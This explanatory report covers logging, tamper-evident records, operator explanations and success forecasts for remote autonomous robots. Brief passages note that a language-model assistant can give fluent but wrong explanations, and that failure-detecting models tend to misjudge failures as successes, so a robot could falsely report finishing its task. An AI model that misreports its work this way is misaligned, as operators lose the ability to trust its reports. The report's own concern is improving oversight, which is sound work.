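A planned international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging by AI systems in general and leaves the choice of data largely to the developer. The 2025 draft, published in part in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), requires developers to choose which events to log according to risk and to explain their criteria. They must also justify the accuracy of time stamps and any limits on memory, and specify what the system does if the log fills up. The draft allows the logging rate to change with circumstances,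 such as increasing during a cyberattack. A robot could also increase its logging rate when it detects a fault.

According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, the draft's requirements for errors cover the failed operation, any retries, the fallback and the recovery steps. A robot that met them would record most of the sequence from fault to fallback.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft stage but was not finalised. *Artificial intelligence*, an undated page from Germany's standards body, DIN, lists the German edition as a project.

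The standard will be voluntary, but it is connected to a binding law. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and a companion European standard on how to comply refers to ISO/IEC 24970. That companion, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was itself only a draft open for comment in May 2026. (Machinery law sets separate retention periods for some logs, and uncrewed ships have their own data-logging rules.)

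### Robots run by learned models

A robot that follows written rules can record a decision as a code, because an engineer can look up the rule. A learned model has no such rule, so investigators may need to run the same model again on the same input. The robot therefore has to record which version of the model it used, the exact images and instructions it received, and any random numbers that affected the result.

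If a copy of the model is kept on shore, the robot only needs to record a 32-byte fingerprint that identifies it. A model with 7 billion parameters would take up about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. Inputs need far more space than the fingerprint. A robot that makes one decision a second from a 307,200-byte image generates 1.1 GB an hour. Compressing the images further would save space but might change the model's output in the replay.

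Two research proposals address parts of this problem. *Traceable World State* (2026) proposes a log of every update to a robot's internal picture of its surroundings, so that engineers can replay how the picture changed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes separate software for robots controlled by language models. The software accepts each action the model proposes, rejects it or requires approval, and records the decision with a reason code and the mission version. Investigators could learn from this log why the software allowed an action, but not why the model proposed it.

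### Detecting changes to the record

The organisation that holds a robot's record may have the most to lose from it. The 2022 draft's checksum detects accidental damage but is not designed to stop a forger, who could alter a record and calculate a new checksum.

A hash chain makes forgery harder. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. In the log that *Traceable World State* proposes, each record includes the hash of the one before:

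*hash of record i = SHA-256(format version, i, hash of record i − 1, new data)*

SHA-256 is a widely used function that produces a 256-bit hash. If someone changes record 500, its hash no longer matches the copy stored in record 501. Updating that copy changes the hash of record 501, so the forger has to recalculate the hash of every later record as well.

After someone alters an entry, a computer can recompute all the later hashes in moments, so the chain protects the log only if somebody else already holds one of the original later hashes. *AuthGuard-R* makes the same point about an attacker who deletes the whole log or replaces it with a new chain. It proposes signing the latest hash at intervals or sending it to a separate trusted service. The longer the interval, the more recent history an attacker could remove without immediate detection.

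Sending a hash works well over slow links. A 256-bit hash takes 3.2 seconds to send at 80 bits per second, and just over four minutes at the Arctic link's 1 bit per second. Investigators can later use it to check whether gigabytes of data that the robot could never transmit have been altered. A vehicle with no link under an ice shelf can't send a hash until it comes out, so everything it records there is unprotected until then.

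The choice of recipient matters too. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a paper on software agents, argues that people cannot rely on a log service run by one party to a dispute. *NovaFabric* (2026), also on software agents, has independent witnesses all sign each checkpoint, which makes it harder for a dishonest operator to show different versions of the log to different people. For a research vehicle, the witnesses might be an insurer and another university.

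The log reader in *Traceable World State* checks the whole log before it returns any data and stops at the first invalid record. If a crash corrupted one record out of a million, investigators using it would get only an error message and a line number. They need a reader that returns the undamaged records before and after the corrupted one and marks the gap.

Even an intact chain with independent witnesses shows only that nobody has changed the record since the witnesses received its hash. It can't show that the robot recorded everything, or that what it recorded was true. For example, a hash chain on Schiaparelli would have preserved the lander's incorrect calculation that it was below ground. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) makes a similar distinction for ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. Its security features protect messages in transit but don't show that the data match the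 robot's physical state.

### Getting the record back

In 2020, Winfield and colleagues described a rugged recorder that would survive an accident. In aircraft, the memory sits in a case that resists impact, fire and water pressure, and a beacon helps searchers find it. Hardened memory justifies its weight only if someone can reach it. Such memory would have helped with Autosub3, which a ship recovered, but probably not with Autosub2, which stayed under the ice.

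In a nuclear store, contamination may prevent people from retrieving a robot even when they know exactly where it is. The recorder then needs to be able to send its data to another robot by cable or short-range radio. It also needs spare copies of the data or error-correcting codes, since radiation can alter stored bits.

A robot can release a capsule containing a copy of the record. In open water, the capsule could float to the surface and transmit the record by satellite. Under an ice shelf, it would be stuck against the ice unless currents happened to carry it out, as they did the Antarctic float that returned after nine months. The release mechanism also adds weight and can fail.

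The remaining option is to send the most important part of the record in fragments. Suppose a vehicle summarises its last 200 events in eight bytes each and splits the resulting 1,600 bytes into 50 fragments of 32 bytes. If the link loses one fragment in five at random, sending the full set three times gives a 67% chance that every fragment arrives at least once. Sending it five times, which takes 250 transmissions, raises the chance to 98%.

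An erasure code does better by adding fragments calculated from the originals, so that the receiver can rebuild the message from any 50 fragments. Sending 75 coded fragments gives a better than 99% chance of success and takes four minutes at 80 bits per second, ignoring headers. At 1 bit per second it takes more than five hours, so the vehicle would need enough power to keep transmitting for that long after the fault. If it lost all power immediately, investigators would have only the fragments it had already sent.

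## How can a robot explain its decisions to a distant operator?

An operator may have only minutes to understand a robot's decision, while investigators may have weeks to study its record. The operator usually has one question about something the robot has just done or will not do. If the robot is far away, the answer must fit within the limits of the communication link or come from software at the operator's end.

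### Three questions

An operator may ask why the robot did something. Luckcuck and colleagues expect people to phrase this question as a comparison, such as why the robot took one route instead of another. The robot can answer from its record if the record includes the reasons for its actions.

"Why not do something else?" is harder to answer, because the robot may never have considered the alternative. *Explainable Planning* (2017) proposes making the planner, the software that works out a sequence of actions, follow the operator's suggestion and then comparing the new plan with the original. In one example, the planner must use a rover that the original plan left idle. The new plan is no faster and has more actions, so it is worse. The comparison shows that the suggestion doesn't help, but it doesn't explain why. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) proposes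 a similar method that compares the plans' costs.

When an operator asks why a robot can't do a task, the robot has no plan to explain. The method in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) lists the waypoints that any successful plan would have to reach, then reports the first one the robot can't reach. In its example, a rover on a grid has to collect soil from cell 1 and rock from cell 24, and the method reports that it can't reach cell 13. The operator then knows where the problem is, but still has to find out whether the cause is the terrain or the battery.

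A language model can let people ask about a robot's decisions in ordinary words. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a chat assistant for scientists who work with a lunar rover's planner. If a scientist wants the rover to visit sites in a different order, the assistant can rerun the planner with that order, but it cannot override the planner. Users can trace the facts the assistant takes from code and data to a particular version of a file. They need this because a language model can write a fluent explanation that is wrong.

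### What the operator needs to know

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which describes what an operator's display should show about an autonomous system. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) traces the model partly to Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which separates noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The table applies the model's three levels to the nuclear waste store rover, which drove to waypoint C after detecting an obstacle on its way to B.

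| SAT level | What the operator learns | What the rover could report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the robot is doing | Driving to C, B skipped |
| 2 | Why | Obstacle detected between A and B |
| 3 | What it expects to happen | Arrival at C in two minutes, no radiation reading from B |

These levels sort information by content, whereas the levels in IEEE 7001 grade what a system discloses to each group of people.

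Lyons published a separate framework in 2013 that also covers the robot's information about the people it works with, including how they have divided the tasks. For a distant robot, this could mean simply reporting the number of the last command it received. An operator who has sent three commands over a poor link could then tell which one the robot is following.

### A design for answering from the robot's own reasoning

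Luckcuck and colleagues' architecture sends all of the robot's information through a "central executive", which contains an agent that makes the high-level decisions and an explainer that answers questions about them. To avoid a bottleneck, other components can communicate directly as long as the central executive receives a copy.

The agent works with beliefs (what it takes to be true about itself and its surroundings), desires (its long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is pursuing now). Engineers write its plans in advance. The design limits neural networks to narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in images, because explicit beliefs and plans are easier to inspect.

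When the rover changes course, the explanation takes shape in five steps:

1. The sensors detect something between waypoints A and B.
2. The agent turns the reading into a belief that there is an obstacle.
3. The rover must not collide with obstacles, so the agent abandons B and selects a plan for reaching C.
4. The explainer stores the reading, the belief and the plan that the belief triggered.
5. When the operator asks why the rover went to C, the explainer follows this chain backwards and composes an answer.

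The explainer could add a camera image of the supposed obstacle so that the operator could see whether the rover had stopped for a fallen drum or a shadow.

A refused action leaves no such chain. When the nuclear inspector asks why the rover can't go to waypoint X, which its map shows is too close to a waste drum, the explainer gives the agent the instruction as a dry run. The agent tries to select a plan, finds it can't carry one out, and returns the condition that blocked it, which the explainer puts into words. The agent's software would have to be modified to support this. Inspectors could also use dry runs in a simulator before anyone connects the agent to a real robot.

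An operator can't tell from a correct refusal at X whether a drum is missing from the map. The refusal also covers only one instruction. For broader assurance, Luckcuck and colleagues point to model checking, in which software exhaustively examines how the agent's program can behave. Model checking could prove, for example, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination, but whether the rover is actually there depends on its sensors.

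This design has not been tested, so it provides no evidence that operators would understand the answers or get them in time. It also would not suit a robot in which a single neural network turns camera images directly into movements, because that robot has no explicit beliefs or plans to report.

### Asking people what they want explained

Some of the same researchers had already interviewed 16 people with a stake in nuclear robotics. They presented scenarios, asked what information each person would want, and compared the answers with how people explain their own behaviour. Such a small sample can reveal needs that a designer has overlooked, but not how common each need is among operators, regulators and maintenance staff. Luckcuck and colleagues accept that their two types of explanation, for actions the robot took and actions it refused to take, may need extending for a particular system.

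Preferences also vary with the behaviour being explained. Luckcuck and colleagues cite an experiment with 30 people in which some actions were best explained by their goal and others by the condition that made them possible. In another, with 38 people, participants preferred explanations that gave a cause and a goal, but these were also longer and more detailed, which could account for the preference.

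Emergency responders may care more about other qualities in a robot than its ability to explain itself. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022) reports on a field exercise with KHG, Germany's nuclear emergency service, whose responders put reliability first and preferred robots that were simple and easy to learn. They were also cautious about new autonomous functions and interfaces that nobody had systematically evaluated, which would include a new tool for explaining the robot's decisions.

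### MIRIAM: asking about an underwater vehicle

MIRIAM is a chat interface from Heriot-Watt University and the company SeeByte for operators of underwater vehicles and other remote robots. It runs beside a chart of the vehicle's path. According to *MIRIAM* (2018), operators can ask about a vehicle's status, plan, arrival time and faults. The software also sends unprompted warnings, such as for a critically low battery, and pins the most serious ones on the screen.

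*Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes software that answers an operator's "why" questions about a vehicle's actions. An expert watches videos of missions and explains aloud what the vehicle is doing, and the researchers turn these explanations into a decision tree. When the operator asks a question, the software compares the tree with the mission's status and history and lists the possible reasons. It labels the confidence of each reason "high" above 80%, "medium" from 40% to 80% and "low" below 40%.

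In a sample conversation, the operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. MIRIAM gives two reasons with medium confidence: the vehicle is getting a GPS fix, or it is moving to its safe depth of 5 metres. When the operator asks again later, MIRIAM has enough information to give a single answer with high confidence, which is the GPS fix. In another conversation, the operator asks why the vehicle is not getting a fix, and MIRIAM replies that the rules for that leg of the journey do not allow it.

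Developers can use this method with any kind of autonomy software, including learned models. But the decision tree contains an expert's account of the vehicle, not the vehicle's own reasoning, so a plausible answer can miss the real cause. "High confidence" means only that the mission data closely fits the expert's account.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues also had to decide whether to show every possible reason or only the most certain ones. Operators who see every reason are less likely to miss the right one, but have more to read. Informal feedback suggested that phrases such as "it is likely" could reduce users' confidence in the system, so such phrases may be unsuitable for high-risk work.

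*A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018) describes MIRIAM, which regularly collects vehicle data and stores it in a database for operators to query. An operator can therefore get an answer without waiting for a question to reach the vehicle. The answer should include the age of its data, because the vehicle may have changed course since it last reported.

The evidence that MIRIAM helps is modest. Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *Keep Me in the Loop*, found evidence that it can help operators of any cognitive style keep track of what vehicles are doing. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020) reports that MIRIAM's explanations "marginally improved" operators' understanding of what the vehicles were doing and how they worked. The content and presentation of the explanations also affected how that understanding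 developed.

A chat interface can also misread its user. *Automation Bias with a Conversational Interface* describes an experiment in which software translated people's written reports into a formal language, and they could accept or reject each translation. The software was right 92% of the time, but some people also accepted its wrong translations. The researchers suspect that people became complacent because the software was usually right. In MIRIAM's sample conversations, some answers give only the reason for the behaviour the operator asked about, while others also repeat the behaviour, as in "the vehicle is spiralling down to…", which gives the operator a chance to notice a misreading.

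### Explaining the Perseverance rover's schedule

NASA's Perseverance rover normally followed fixed schedules from Earth until October 2023. Since then, its onboard planner has chosen when to start each activity, within limits set by the team, and has revised the schedule when activities finish early, run late or fail. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that it had carried out 384 plans covering 656 Martian days by 25 September 2025. The rover's day can now differ from the one its operators planned, so they need to understand the difference.

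Before sending a plan to the Mars 2020 rover, the team runs the rover's core scheduling algorithm on Earth. If an activity doesn't fit, a tool called Crosscheck shows why. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes how the tool works.

The scheduler places activities in order of priority and never moves them afterwards, because reconsidering them would take the rover's slow processor too long. Crosscheck first looks for the earliest point in this order at which the activity would fail. It reruns the scheduler with about half of the activities that come before that activity, then repeatedly halves the range that could contain this point. With 64 possible points, this takes six runs.

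Crosscheck then looks for the smallest set of constraints that conflict. It checks each constraint alone, then every pair, then larger groups until it finds a conflict. For example, a 30-minute observation might have to fit between 10:00 and 12:00 but start only after a drive that ends at 11:45. The scheduler could satisfy either constraint alone, but together they leave only 15 minutes. Crosscheck would identify this pair, and the planners could extend the window or move the drive. The search covers seven types of constraint, so Crosscheck has at most 127 combinations to check. In realistic plans, the largest conflicting set contained three constraints.

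An energy shortage may have no single cause, so Crosscheck lists the activities that used energy before the failure, starting with the one that used the most. The 2020 version could list activities from before the battery was last full, even though these could not have contributed to the shortage.

The planners tested Crosscheck in weekly sessions during its development. Agrawal and colleagues report that users could usually tell from Crosscheck's notes what to change, although people without a scheduling background found some of the terms unfamiliar. This is the developers' account of user feedback, not a controlled test.

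The rover team needs telemetry to explain what happened on Mars. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes a dashboard that shows how the schedule changed during the day, and a tool that produces an "as-run" copy of the plan with the updated times. The team can also load the last known schedule into a simulator built from the rover's flight software.

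The rover can send data to Earth, where computers use a simulator to work out the explanation. This suits a rover whose scheduler runs several thousand times slower than on a typical laptop, and it avoids sending long explanations over the link. But the simulator relies on predicted temperatures and battery charge, so its schedule may differ from the rover's.

Operators also had to learn how the planner behaves in general. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* that activities start as early as their limits allow about nine times out of ten, even if this wastes energy. Experienced operators might instead expect the planner to minimise heating or the rover's time awake, and teaching them the early-start rule spares them from asking the same question every day. Some workarounds for heating were invisible to users, and at times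 the rover seemed to defy the laws of physics.

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) reports that JPL trained more than 150 staff in seven sessions. An expert on the planner also joined the operations team for about six months to interpret the planner's behaviour. At first, the planner could change when activities happened but not the order, which left operators with fewer surprises to explain.

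Between October 2023 and early 2025, 25 of the mission's 159 anomaly reports concerned the new system, and none forced the team to stop using it. This is good evidence that people can operate a distant robot that changes its own schedule, but it doesn't show how much the explanation tools helped, because JPL introduced them along with the training, the expert and the early restrictions.

### Does more explanation help?

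Experiments can separate the effect of an explanation from the effects of training and experience. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* describes an experiment in which participants directed several uncrewed vehicles while software recommended a best plan and a backup. Each participant worked with three levels of transparency, and the researchers measured performance, trust and workload.

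Experiments of this kind have had mixed results. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) compared four ways of displaying information to people who controlled robots together. Their trust in the interface differed between the displays (p = 0.005), but the display with no added transparency tied for the lowest trust with one that had some. Their ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly (p = 0.206). A small experiment can miss a real difference, so a result like this does not prove that transparency has no effect.

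*Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) tested ways of controlling and displaying large groups of robots. The researchers expected one combination of control and display to give operators both better awareness and a lower workload, but the results did not support this. Operators who had to direct the robots may have perceived the robots' behaviour better than those whose robots could decide without them. If so, a supervisor who steps in only occasionally may need more help from the display.

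Chiyah Garcia and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which "why" and "why not" explanations both improved people's understanding, but only "why" explanations increased their trust. However, an operator should trust a robot less after learning that it has misread its surroundings, so an explanation that lowers trust may be working as intended.

Luckcuck and colleagues' concern that too much detail could delay an operator has some support. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) found that people who were kept better informed had to put in more effort, but were less frustrated by the work and thought they performed better. In a US military experiment, access to a software assistant's reasoning made operators less complacent, but not after the researchers added information that made the situation ambiguous. Showing the reasoning had little effect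 in a follow-up experiment.

A short explanation that leaves the operator unsure what to do may therefore be worse than a longer one that makes that clear. Connell and colleagues similarly concluded from Perseverance that adding capabilities did not always improve the software, and that designers had to consider the operators' mental load.

Giving explanations only on request reduces the load, but the operator has to know there is something to ask about. The waste-store rover should therefore report, unprompted, that it has skipped B and will have no reading from there. It can keep the image of the obstacle and the rest of its reasoning until someone asks for them. On Mars, where getting an answer takes at least several minutes, it would make sense to include a short reason code with every unexpected change.

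## Can a robot report how likely it is to succeed?

Operators on Earth can learn from a reason code why a rover changed its plan, but only after it has done so. When operators can't intervene during a mission, they make their most important choices before it starts. They need a forecast of how likely the robot is to succeed to decide whether to send it, by which route and with what limits.

Ran's team faced them before every dive. The National Oceanography Centre's risk procedure uses experts' estimates. A vehicle that could assess itself would add an estimate for the particular dive, based on that day's battery charge, sensor condition and route.

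Forecasts can also help operators avoid taking control at the wrong moment. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) includes interviews with people who supervised search robots underground. One interviewee recalled that operators who lacked confidence in the robots' autonomy had taken manual control, rolled the robots over and damaged hardware.

### More than a classifier's confidence

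A self-assessment covers a whole task and is easily confused with the confidence score that an image classifier attaches to a single result. If the waste-store rover's classifier labels an object "drum" with 98% confidence, the score applies to one object in one image and doesn't account for the battery, the wheels or the rest of the route. If the rover must identify 20 objects correctly to finish its patrol, and each identification has an independent 98% chance of being right, its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Its chance of finishing the patrol is lower still, because it could also run out of charge.

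*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that people can't judge what a robot can do from one performance, as they often do with a colleague, because robots succeed and fail in distinctly non-human ways. It calls for robots to calculate their own limits and report them in terms that a non-specialist can use.

### Outcome assessment, step by step

One way to produce a forecast is outcome assessment, which relies on a simulator of the robot and its surroundings:

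1. The operator specifies the task and the results that would count as success.
2. Software simulates the task many times, varying the uncertain conditions at random, such as currents, battery capacity and sensor errors.
3. The software counts the runs that meet each goal.
4. The robot reports the share for each goal.
5. During the task, the robot compares its observations with the simulator's predictions. If they differ too much, it repeats the simulation from its current position and reports again.

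For example, suppose an under-ice vehicle returns with a complete map in 150 of 200 simulated dives. The forecast is 75%, and its standard error is:

*√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points*

If a vehicle completes its map in 150 of 200 runs, its forecast for completing the map is 75%, with a 95% range of roughly 69% to 81%. If it returns, with or without a complete map, in 190 of the same runs, its forecast for returning is 95%. The two goals need separate figures because the owner might accept a one-in-four chance of an incomplete map but not a one-in-twenty chance of losing the vehicle.

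The standard error measures only the error from random sampling. If the simulator leaves out a strong current, running it 20,000 times would cut the standard error to 0.3 percentage points but would not correct the error caused by the missing current.

Some outcome assessment scores reflect more than the share of runs that succeed. The score in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* also depends on how far the results lie above or below the target. Two robots that each succeed in 75% of runs can therefore receive different scores if one misses the target by much more than the other when it fails. The software can translate the score into words, with "good confidence" starting at 0.6, but a score of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance of success.

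### When to forecast again

A forecast made before departure can go out of date within minutes, but repeating it constantly takes a lot of computing time. In the same experiments, an assessment with only ten simulated runs took 46 seconds on average, and the robot was supposed to finish its drive in 60 seconds. On a processor a thousand times slower, each assessment would take almost 13 hours. With ten runs, a forecast of 75% would also have a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

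The robot therefore makes a much quicker check, lasting about 0.003 seconds, of how surprising its latest observation is. The surprise index is the total probability of all the outcomes that were less likely, according to the simulator, than the one the robot observed. It runs from 0 (most surprising) to 1. Suppose the simulator predicts that a rover will travel 10 metres, with a standard deviation of half a metre, and the rover travels only 9. The rover is two standard deviations short, so the index is just under 0.05 if the predictions follow a normal distribution. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), an index below 0.05 triggered a new forecast. Raising this threshold keeps the forecast more accurate but takes more computing time.

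In a test of the method, a simulated robot had to choose one of three delivery points and avoid craters, with 100 deliveries per condition. When the obstacles moved without warning, the robot that repeated its forecast completed significantly more deliveries than one that forecast only at the start. The two did equally well when the obstacles did not move. The test shows that new forecasts can improve a robot's own choices, but it did not involve human operators.

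### The five factors of FaMSeC

Outcome assessment is part of a framework called factorized machine self-confidence (FaMSeC), which Israelsen, Ahmed and others developed at the University of Colorado Boulder. It divides a robot's self-assessment into five factors. The examples below are hypothetical low scores for the waste-store rover.

| Factor | What it assesses | Example of a low score |
|---|---|---|
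| Outcome | Whether the plan is likely to give acceptable results | Few simulated patrols finish before the battery runs low |
| Solver quality | How close the plan is to one from a trusted planner | The planner had time to find only a rough route |
| Model quality | Whether predictions match observations | The floor is more slippery than in the simulator |
| Alignment with the user | Whether the robot has interpreted the command correctly | "Check the drums" could mean photographs or radiation readings |
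| Past experience | How the robot did on similar tasks | The rover has never patrolled such a crowded room |

Separate scores help the operator decide what to do. For example, more computing time might fix a poor plan, but it won't correct a mismatch between a slippery floor and the simulator. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) also sketches a single overall score, which would be quicker to read but could hide one very bad factor behind four good ones.

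Much of the framework is still a proposal. Israelsen and colleagues give detailed methods only for the outcome and solver factors, and the surprise index measures model quality. They say the other factors pose fundamental difficulties. For instance, a robot can't easily calculate whether it has misunderstood what somebody wanted.

### Do forecasts improve operators' choices?

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports the main experiment with human operators. In it, 155 people recruited online guided a simulated robot across a grid containing craters and debris. They could let the robot drive, drive it themselves or abort the task. They could see only the area near the robot and places it had already explored.

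Before each task, the robot simulated its drive 100 times. It then reported its confidence to participants in the "informed" condition on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Other participants received reports chosen at random. Everyone also did some tasks with no report. The researchers separately varied how well the robot drove.

Participants failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none (p < 0.0001). The effect was moderate, at 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for having a robot that drove well. Participants also aborted tasks more often when the robot gave a report, so giving up sooner may partly explain the drop in failures.

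Each task started with 5 points towards a bonus. Participants lost all 5 if the task failed, 3 if they aborted it, and 0.1 for each manual move. A participant who aborted at once would therefore keep 2 points, while one who let the robot drive would keep 5 if it succeeded and none if it failed. Aborting was the better choice whenever the robot's chance of success fell below 40%, unless the participant could improve the odds by driving. A percentage would have been more useful for this decision than the word "fair".

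Two features of the analysis weaken the result. It compared informed reports only with no reports, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the reports being accurate. It also treated 904 task outcomes as independent, although each participant contributed several. Participants' trust in the robot rose slightly with informed reports, but not significantly. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) lists increased trust among its findings, but the project page *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making* shows that both papers describe the same 155 people.

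Unlike Ran's team, the participants could also take over at any moment. An earlier study by Israelsen is closer to a launch decision, because supervisors had to assign or reject delivery tasks for simulated vehicles. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) reports that FaMSeC scores helped those supervisors tell which tasks were within the vehicles' limits. Neither study used a real robot that its operators could lose.

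### Checking forecasts against results

A robot's estimate of its chance of success is useful only if it matches how often the robot succeeds. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines a perfectly calibrated robot in the usual way, as one that succeeds in 80% of the trials for which it reports 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast informative. Suppose three robots each make ten dives, and eight of each robot's dives succeed.

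| Robot | Forecast before the eight successes | Forecast before the two failures | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| B | 100% | 100% | 0.20 |
| C | 90% | 30% | 0.026 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so a lower score is better. For robot A, the score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.16. *CUAAudit* (2026), a study of models that judge whether software agents have finished their tasks, uses the same measure.

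Robot A is perfectly calibrated over these ten dives, but its forecasts don't help its team choose which dive to cancel. Robot C's forecasts are a little too low before the successes and too high before the failures, but its team could have used them to avoid both losses. C has the best Brier score because the score rewards both calibration and telling likely successes from likely failures.

Remote robots rarely go on enough missions for a good test of their forecasts. If a robot forecasts a 90% chance of success before each of 50 missions and only 40 succeed, its forecasts are probably too high, because a result at least that poor would occur only about 2% of the time if they were accurate. If 8 of 10 missions succeed, the success rate is the same, but accurate forecasts would be followed by a result at least that poor about 26% of the time. Engineers can get more data by testing forecasts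 for shorter tasks, such as reaching the next waypoint, though success at these doesn't guarantee a safe return.

### Robots that run on learned models

Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The network can attach a probability to each movement it selects, but that probability is not necessarily a good estimate of whether the task will succeed. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* found that these robots' confidence was poorly calibrated and proposed two lightweight corrections. One combines the model's confidence across different wordings of the same instruction, and the other adjusts the confidence separately for each part of a movement.

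A vision-language model, which interprets images and text but doesn't drive the robot, can also be used to monitor for danger. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta et al., 2026) tested three such models on recordings from mobile robots indoors and in outdoor crowds. The models classified 34,912 frames as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Qwen was the most accurate overall, but InternVL was better at giving early warnings in several set-ups. A team choosing a model by accuracy alone could therefore pick one that warns too late. Because the tests used only recordings, they don't show whether a robot could have acted on the warnings in time.

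Models often misjudge whether a robot has succeeded even after the attempt is over, although this should be easier than predicting the outcome. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell successes from failures in 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model averaged 0.77, and none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depended on close physical contact, such as fitting a peg fully into its hole.

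When the images were unclear, the models tended to judge that the robot had succeeded, so a remote robot relying on one could falsely report that it had completed a task. Longer reasoning didn't fix this. Cropping the images to the area that decided the outcome raised the best model's average by 2.3 points, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. The models were also given no force readings, although four of the data sources included force or sound recordings. A robot that can use force readings to check whether a peg is in place might do better.

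Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than all but the smallest general-purpose model. One was Guardian, which Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) had reported as the best available on three real-world tests. In FailBench it averaged only 0.63 overall, though it scored 0.85, the highest of any model, on failures made from a collection of robot recordings that its developers had also used for training. A buyer should therefore ask for test results on the robot and in the place where the detector will be used.

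*LabRobFail* (2026) also found low accuracy in chemistry laboratories. Four general-purpose models detected failures with 47% to 60% accuracy, and none identified the time of the failure correctly in more than 14% of cases. All these tests used robots in ordinary surroundings, and murky water or radiation-damaged images would probably make failures harder to detect.

Some failure detectors use signals from inside the robot's controller while it works. Navasardyan and colleagues explain that most of these need only successful runs to set their alarm threshold, which suits a remote robot with few recorded failures. But some lose accuracy when the lighting changes or new objects appear.

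### Conditions the robot's model leaves out

A robot is least able to assess itself in conditions that its model omits, and those are often the conditions in which its operator most needs a warning. If an under-ice vehicle's simulator contains no ridges hanging from the ice, none of its simulated dives will hit one, so the vehicle could report, just before hitting a real ridge, that it has a 95% chance of returning.

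The surprise index can reveal some omissions. An unexpected current would slow the vehicle, and its position would soon differ from the prediction. But a ridge might cause no surprising reading until the collision. Designers also have to choose which readings to check, so they can miss a hazard that affects only the readings they left out.

After a surprise, the robot's new forecast will still be wrong unless the robot can add what it has found to the simulator. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, a real robot met sandbags and a cardboard box that were missing from its model. The researchers had put coded markers on these obstacles so that the robot could identify them, an aid that a robot under an ice shelf would not have.

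*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues) proposes a method that a robot can use before, during and after a task to check whether the assumptions behind its design still hold, such as the accuracy of its map or the grip of its wheels. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second estimate, of how likely the robot's forecast of success or failure is to be correct, and reports tests on simulated navigation and a robot arm. If the second estimate is low, an operator could treat a forecast of success with caution. But the second estimate can also be wrong if a hazard doesn't affect anything the robot measures.

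Engineers can test for this weakness by leaving a hazard out of the simulator and checking whether the forecast falls before the robot reaches that hazard. A robot that will be out of contact can use the forecast in its rule for turning back. For example, the under-ice vehicle might turn back whenever its forecast chance of returning drops below 90%, provided it can still get out.

### No standard requires a forecast yet

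No standard appears to require a robot to report its chance of success. A robot can answer the "what would you do if …?" questions in IEEE 7001 by describing its behaviour, without estimating whether that behaviour would work. The anomaly and action reports that ECSS requires cover only what has already happened. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how self-assessments relate to formal methods of certifying autonomous systems.

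A whole-number percentage fits into seven bits, so bandwidth does not prevent a robot from reporting its chance of success. Customers could already require such forecasts by contract. The contract would need to specify the goal, the conditions the simulator must cover, the number of runs and when the robot must forecast again. It should also require the builder to supply past forecasts with their results, because a forecast of 90% means little until someone has checked how often the robot succeeds after reporting it.

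## What do the rules for uncrewed ships and drones require?

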